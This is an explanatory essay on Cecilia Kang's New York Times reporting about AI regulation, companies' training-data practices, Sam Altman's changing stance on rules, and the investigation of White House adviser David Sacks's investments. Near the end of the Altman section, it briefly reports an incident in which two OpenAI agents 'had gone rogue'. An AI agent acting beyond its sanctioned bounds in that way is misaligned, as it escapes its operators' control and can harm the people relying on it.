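Kang and Satariano's first explanation was that AI was advancing faster than governments could learn about it, a problem made worse by slow bureaucracies and a fear of overregulation. But their evidence suggests that the companies' interests mattered at least as much, and better-informed lawmakers would still have faced pressure from the industry. Many companies preferred nonbinding codes and lobbied to soften proposed laws. Industry groups warned Europe that regulation would leave it behind the United States, while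 in Washington, companies warned that China might pull ahead.

### How companies gathered training data

Kang's next large AI investigation examined what the companies had done to build their models. *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I.* appeared on 6 April 2024 with five bylines, which Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2024) lists as Cade Metz, Kang, Sheera Frenkel, Stuart A. Thompson and Nico Grant. Metz was the only guest on an episode of the Times's podcast The Daily about the findings, which suggests that he had a leading part, but the individual contributions are not public.

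Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, and more good text generally makes a better model. Metz and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI had exhausted the reputable English-language text on the internet by late 2021. Its researchers built a tool that transcribed YouTube videos, which gave the company conversational text for training. The reporters also found that OpenAI, Google and Meta had ignored corporate policies, changed their own rules and discussed ways around copyright law in their search for data.

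The evidence about Meta was unusually direct because the reporters had recordings of internal meetings. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the company's work on generative AI, told colleagues that Meta could not match ChatGPT without more data. Business managers, engineers and lawyers met almost daily in March and April 2023 to solve the problem. In a passage reproduced by the technology blog jmason (2024), they talked about having summarised books and essays from the internet without permission. They also discussed taking more, even if that led to lawsuits. One lawyer raised "ethical" concerns about taking artists' intellectual property, and nobody replied.

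Recordings are better evidence than the recollections of anonymous employees, on which much of the Times's earlier Facebook reporting relied. They show what Meta's staff knew and considered, but not whether the practice was illegal, which depends on how courts apply fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The Times also had a stake in that question, having sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training their systems on its articles. The lawsuit does not change what people said in the meetings, but it is a reason to read the article's legal framing with some care.

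### From asking for rules to asking for fewer

Kang's coverage changed again when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That February, *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*, by Kang and Metz, described how Altman had adapted to the new president. Altman watched the inauguration from an overflow room, while Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had become his rival, had a prime place on the dais. But days earlier Altman had spoken to Trump by phone for 25 minutes about an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the administration's AI plans.

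Altman told Trump on a call that the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence, or technology that matches human intelligence, during Trump's presidency. Kang and Metz attributed this to three people familiar with the call (The Japan Times, 2025). In 2023, Altman had impressed lawmakers with his candour about AI's risks. With Trump, the reporters wrote, he appealed to the president-elect's love of a big story and a big deal.

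In March 2025, Kang broadened her coverage to the whole industry with *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules*. She wrote that for just over two years technology leaders had, unusually, asked Washington to regulate them, but that since Trump's election many wanted the government to stay out of their way.

Meta, Google, OpenAI and others asked the administration to block state AI laws and to declare it legal to train models on copyrighted material. The 2024 investigation had covered the same three companies, and Meta's staff had worried that this kind of copying might bring lawsuits. The companies also wanted public support for building their products, including access to federal data, easier access to energy for their computers, and tax breaks and grants.

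Altman's testimony on 8 May 2025, his first before the Senate since the 2023 hearing, fits Kang's account well. In 2023 his "number one" recommendation for making AI safe was a licensing agency. In 2025 he said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a summary that describes the rejected proposal slightly differently, as a requirement that developers vet their own systems before release. Either way, Altman opposed a mandatory check of the kind he had once asked for.

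A senator also asked Altman about a milder idea, letting the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set AI standards. "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," Altman replied. He still supported "sensible regulation", as long as it "does not slow us down".

The setting accounts for some of the contrast, since witnesses answer the questions they are asked. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, pointed out that the 2025 hearing was about competition with China, while lawmakers in 2023 had concentrated on safety and regulation. Even so, Goldman found that Altman had gone from mentioning AI safety dozens of times to barely mentioning it, and a change of topic cannot explain why he rejected his own earlier proposal.

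It is less clear that the industry as a whole reversed itself. Kang had already reported in 2023 that companies were lobbying to weaken proposed rules while their executives publicly called for regulation, and IBM had opposed regulating the technology itself from the start. Part of the change after Trump's election may have been that companies could say openly what they had previously said in private. This is consistent with Kang's statement that leaders had "in some cases reversed course".

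The companies made progress on their first request that December, when Trump signed an executive order intended to override state laws that limit the AI industry. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Neuter State A.I. Laws* (2025) called the order a win for technology companies that had lobbied against regulation. It is unconfirmed whether Kang wrote that Times article. Her main bylined work on AI in late 2025 was the shared investigation of David Sacks, the White House adviser.

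Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections* excerpted a Times article about AI companies' spending on the 2026 midterm elections. The subject also fit Kang's beat, but Theodore Schleifer wrote the article. He covered two super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, one allied with Anthropic and the other with OpenAI. Together they had already spent nearly $24 million and promised over $100 million more.

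Altman's position has kept changing. In June 2026 he planned to urge Congress not to require government approval of new models, while asking for more money for the Commerce Department's voluntary testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). By late July he said he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) linked the change to an incident in which two of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had gone rogue. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 2025 position, which contrasted with the one in 2023, as the company's settled view.

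### Georgetown and Kang's own views

In the spring of 2025, when the lobbying article appeared, Kang was a fellow at Georgetown University in Washington, where she led a discussion group called "AI: Democracy and the Race for Global Domination". Her Georgetown fellowship biography lists her as a national technology correspondent focused on the global race to dominate AI and "the vast lobbying campaign by tech giants to stave off regulations". An undated biography from Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, describes her as a national correspondent covering technology and public policy.

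Those phrases show what Kang considers important, but not which policies she favours. Her news articles also contain judgements, such as the claim that governments were "losing a battle to regulate A.I." A reader could accept that claim while wanting either strict rules or very few. She had gone further about social media, saying that regulators should focus on the design of the apps. She does not appear to have made a comparable public recommendation about AI, or to have said whether she thinks it could cause a catastrophe. The warnings of catastrophe in her articles come from the people she quotes.

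## The 2025 investigation of David Sacks and the response to it

Most of Kang's reporting on AI covered companies trying to influence officials, but David Sacks was an official who had come from the technology industry and still invested in it. The Times published *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) on 30 November, under the bylines of Kang, Tripp Mickle, Ryan Mac, David Yaffe-Bellany and Theodore Schleifer. David McCabe contributed reporting, and three others contributed research. The Times did not say who did which part, but the reporters' usual subjects give some hint, since Mickle writes about Nvidia and other large technology companies, Yaffe-Bellany about cryptocurrency and Kang about regulation.

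### A part-time official

Sacks worked alongside Elon Musk and Peter Thiel as chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal in its early days (Fortune, 2025). He later founded Yammer, a business messaging company that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion, and in 2017 he started Craft Ventures, which has invested in hundreds of start-ups. He also co-hosts All-In, a popular technology podcast. In 2024 he held a $12 million fundraiser for Donald Trump at his San Francisco mansion, and that December Trump chose him as the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had agreed to serve only if he could keep working at Craft.

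He could do both because he was a special government employee, a status meant for outside experts who advise the government temporarily. The law limits such employees to 130 days of service in any 365-day period, and any day with more than trivial work counts. Unlike regular employees, they may accept private pay for time they spend on government work. Sacks took no government salary. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) argued that the ethics rules are looser for these employees because their service is supposed to be short.

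Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on government matters that affect their own finances. An official with a conflict can sell the investment, stay out of the matter, or keep the investment and take part under an ethics waiver, in which the government declares the interest too small to affect the official's work. Sacks received two waivers in March 2025, one for crypto and one for AI. The White House wrote that his remaining investments were "not so substantial" as to influence his service.

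Special government employees often receive waivers, but Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, considered the breadth of Sacks's waivers highly unusual. She called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance" in an NPR story on Michigan Public's website, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

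### Counting the investments

The reporters counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's financial disclosures that he held directly or through Craft, including 449 in companies with ties to AI. The White House had labelled only 11 of the 449 as "A.I. Interests" and had classified the other 438 as software or hardware companies. The reporters included those 438 because the companies advertised AI products or services on their websites, and 41 had "AI" in their names. The waiver listed Palantir, for example, as "software as a service", although the company promoted "A.I.-Powered Automation for Every Decision".

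Gizmodo pointed out that nearly every technology start-up had recently rebranded itself as an AI company, so the count of 449 partly reflects marketing. But the White House had conceded in the waiver that many of the software companies were likely to use AI in their core business eventually. The bigger problem is that the public filings do not give the value of the remaining stakes, and one large holding could matter more than hundreds of small ones. The filings also omit the dates on which Sacks sold the assets he had promised to sell.

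The White House said Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict. He and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto, and they were selling stakes in Meta, Amazon and Musk's xAI. The Times's count does not contradict the 99 percent figure, because that figure covers only companies the White House considered a possible conflict.

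The reporters then matched the investments with policies that Sacks had supported. He helped draft the AI Action Plan, which Trump unveiled in July 2025. The plan promoted American-made autonomous drones for the military, and Sacks had stakes in three defence start-ups that make drones and other products. One of them, Anduril, announced a $159 million Army contract that September for night vision goggles with AI. Anduril said its relationship with the Army predated the plan. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that including military AI in the plan was an "obvious idea".

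The GENIUS Act, which Sacks promoted on television and helped move through Congress, is a stronger example. The law regulates stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a price of $1. Craft owned 7.8 percent of BitGo, which provides services to companies that issue stablecoins. BitGo celebrated the law on its website ("the wait is over") and, two months after Congress passed it, filed to sell shares to the public. Craft's stake would have been worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. Hoffman answered that the law "contained no specific benefit for BitGo".

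### Chip exports and the podcast

The section on chips relies mainly on anonymous sources who knew about White House discussions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wanted to sell the company's AI chips around the world, despite concerns that they could strengthen China's military. He and Sacks met only after Sacks joined the administration, but they soon became close. Five people told the reporters that Sacks opposed rules that would have made it hard for foreign companies to buy American chips for data centres abroad. In May 2025 Sacks negotiated a deal to send 500,000 chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Some White House officials feared that China would gain access to the chips. In July Sacks and Huang met Trump in the Oval Office, and by the end of the meeting Trump had cleared Nvidia to sell chips to China.

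Sacks argued that export bans helped Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, by sending it customers. The position is respectable, and a person with no investments could hold it.

Analysts estimated that Nvidia could make as much as $200 billion from the Emirati sales, the largest sum in the article. The reporters did not say that Sacks owned Nvidia shares, but they reasoned that wider use of the chips would expand the AI industry and so help his investments. Hoffman said that none of Sacks's holdings benefited. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group highly critical of Sacks, later wrote in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that he had held investments in the company that builds Nvidia's chips, but it did not give their size or dates. It also noted that China had so far stopped its own companies from buying the chips that Trump had cleared for sale.

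Sacks had wanted the All-In podcast to host the July summit at which Trump presented the AI plan. The reporters saw a proposal asking sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events at a summit "bringing together President Donald Trump and leading A.I. innovators". Two people said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, stepped in to prevent All-In from being the only host. Hoffman said that the reception never took place and that All-In lost money on the event.

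The reporters estimated ticket sales for the podcast's annual conference at $21 million in 2025, up from $15 million the year before. The podcast had also started selling a $1,200 tequila. Sacks gave up revenue connected to AI and crypto, such as sponsorships, but could share in the money from tickets and tequila.

This evidence shows a conflict of interest, since Sacks helped make policy for industries in which he had hundreds of investments and needed waivers to do so. Proving that he gained personally would require knowing what his remaining stakes were worth, when he sold the others and how much his policies changed their value. Even the BitGo stake belonged to Craft, so only part of any profit would have gone to him. The reporters acknowledged that gaps in his filings made it "difficult to determine whether his government service has netted him profits".

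### Sacks's reply

Sacks responded on X the same day and attached a four-page letter from the defamation law firm Clare Locke to the Times. Facebook had similarly responded to the 2018 investigation with a list of alleged errors.

Sacks argued that he had followed the rules. His lawyers wrote that Congress created the category of special government employee to bring people from private business into government. He had disclosed his holdings, and the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees conflicts of interest in the executive branch, had determined which kinds of AI investment he should sell. Sacks said on All-In that he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars in positions", so the job had cost him money. The lawyers also accused the Times of playing down similar or worse conflicts among Democrats who had held the same status, including Anita Dunn, a former adviser to President Biden,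 and Huma Abedin, a former State Department official.

The ethics office's approval is probably Sacks's best evidence. Warren had questioned it months earlier, writing in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that it was unclear whether the White House had consulted the office before or after Trump fired its director. The cost of Sacks's sales is weaker evidence, because he could have lost money on the investments he sold and still profited from those he kept.

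The lawyers also disputed several facts. According to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*, the Times had removed a reference to a dinner between Sacks and Huang that never happened. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025) reported that the lawyers said the Times had wrongly suggested that Sacks worked for a period without an ethics letter on AI, and called some claims about his influence over government contracts "completely made up".

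The letter urged the Times to "abandon" the article, which suggests that the lawyers wrote it before publication. That would also explain why the published article doesn't mention a dinner with Huang or claim that Sacks lacked an ethics letter. Protos' *David Sacks sends silly legal threat to the New York Times* mocked the wording and pointed out that the lawyers had not requested a retraction, but before publication there was nothing to retract. Sacks complained that for five months, whenever he proved an accusation false, the reporters "pivoted to the next allegation". However, reporters check claims with the subject so that they can drop those that turn out to be wrong.

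Sacks had a better case against the headline, which states as fact that he "is benefiting himself". He wrote that the reporters had "strung together a bunch of anecdotes that don't support the headline". The reporters did call him one of the "winners" from Trump's July orders, but elsewhere they wrote, more carefully, that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit", which is the claim the evidence supports.

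A Times spokesperson told The Block that Times reporters "do not have an agenda" and that the paper remained confident in its work. The spokesperson said the article documented "the ethical complexities and intertwined interests" of Sacks's two roles. This is a fair description of the article and a more modest claim than the headline.

### Supporters and critics

SFGate's *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger* reported that Sacks spent the day of publication resharing his friends' complaints about the Times. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I am grateful we have him," in a post quoted in an article on LexisNexis. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, wrote that America's rivals were "studying David's every move" and that he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary". The investor Marc Andreessen also defended him.

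In their posts, Altman and Benioff praised Sacks's ability, which the reporters had not questioned, and did not address his investments. Some of his defenders were also seeking government action. OpenAI and Andreessen's firm had lobbied for months for an order against state AI laws, a policy Sacks was promoting inside the White House.

Others thought the Times had been too gentle. The political blog emptywheel called the article "a bit of a squish" in *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025). It objected that the reporters had left out Sacks's campaign for a government rescue when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Emptywheel thought this episode best explained why the industry wanted him in Washington, because AI and crypto companies might soon need a much larger bailout. The bank's story would have been useful background, but the larger bailout was a prediction, and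 Sacks had written that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". The Trichordist, another blog, complained that the Times had "buried the lede".

Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, criticised Sacks in the article as an example of ethical conflicts. Less than two weeks later, he told NPR that Sacks's judgment was a "bigger problem" than the conflicts.

### What happened to Sacks

The Times does not appear to have corrected the article, and there is no sign that Sacks sued. In *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called for his resignation and a congressional investigation.

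Democrats in Congress had begun asking questions about Sacks before the article came out. On 17 September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office announced an inquiry by eight lawmakers into whether he had exceeded his 130-day limit. Warren and another senator also asked the inspectors general of the Commerce and State Departments to examine the Emirati chip deal, according to Unchained, a crypto news outlet. The White House said Sacks had no financial interest in the deal.

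No official inquiry is known to have resulted from the article. The Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterm elections could change that. On 18 November Robert Garcia, who is due to become chairman of the House oversight committee, told 12 people to preserve records for future investigations. House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026) lists the main subjects as the Trump family's profits, corporate corruption, the Department of Homeland Security and the Jeffrey Epstein files, but one letter concerns Nvidia's donations and the favourable regulation it allegedly received.

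The article did not noticeably weaken Sacks. Eleven days after it appeared, Trump signed the order against state AI laws, which Sacks had helped shape after several failed attempts. Sacks resigned as czar in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. There is no evidence that the Times's reporting caused the move.

Sacks still had influence over AI policy. Trump planned to sign an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI on 21 May 2026, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls to the president from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed a narrower version privately on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models before release, so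 that both can find and fix software weaknesses. The government gets up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the original proposal (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any plan for mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It is unclear which changes, if any, Sacks had asked for.

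In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had "privately researched" whether Sacks could profit personally from blocking regulation, according to Kaloi (2026) in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*. The Times had raised the same question. The week of the Journal's report, Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later, he phoned in to a live All-In event, where Sacks was on stage with Huang.
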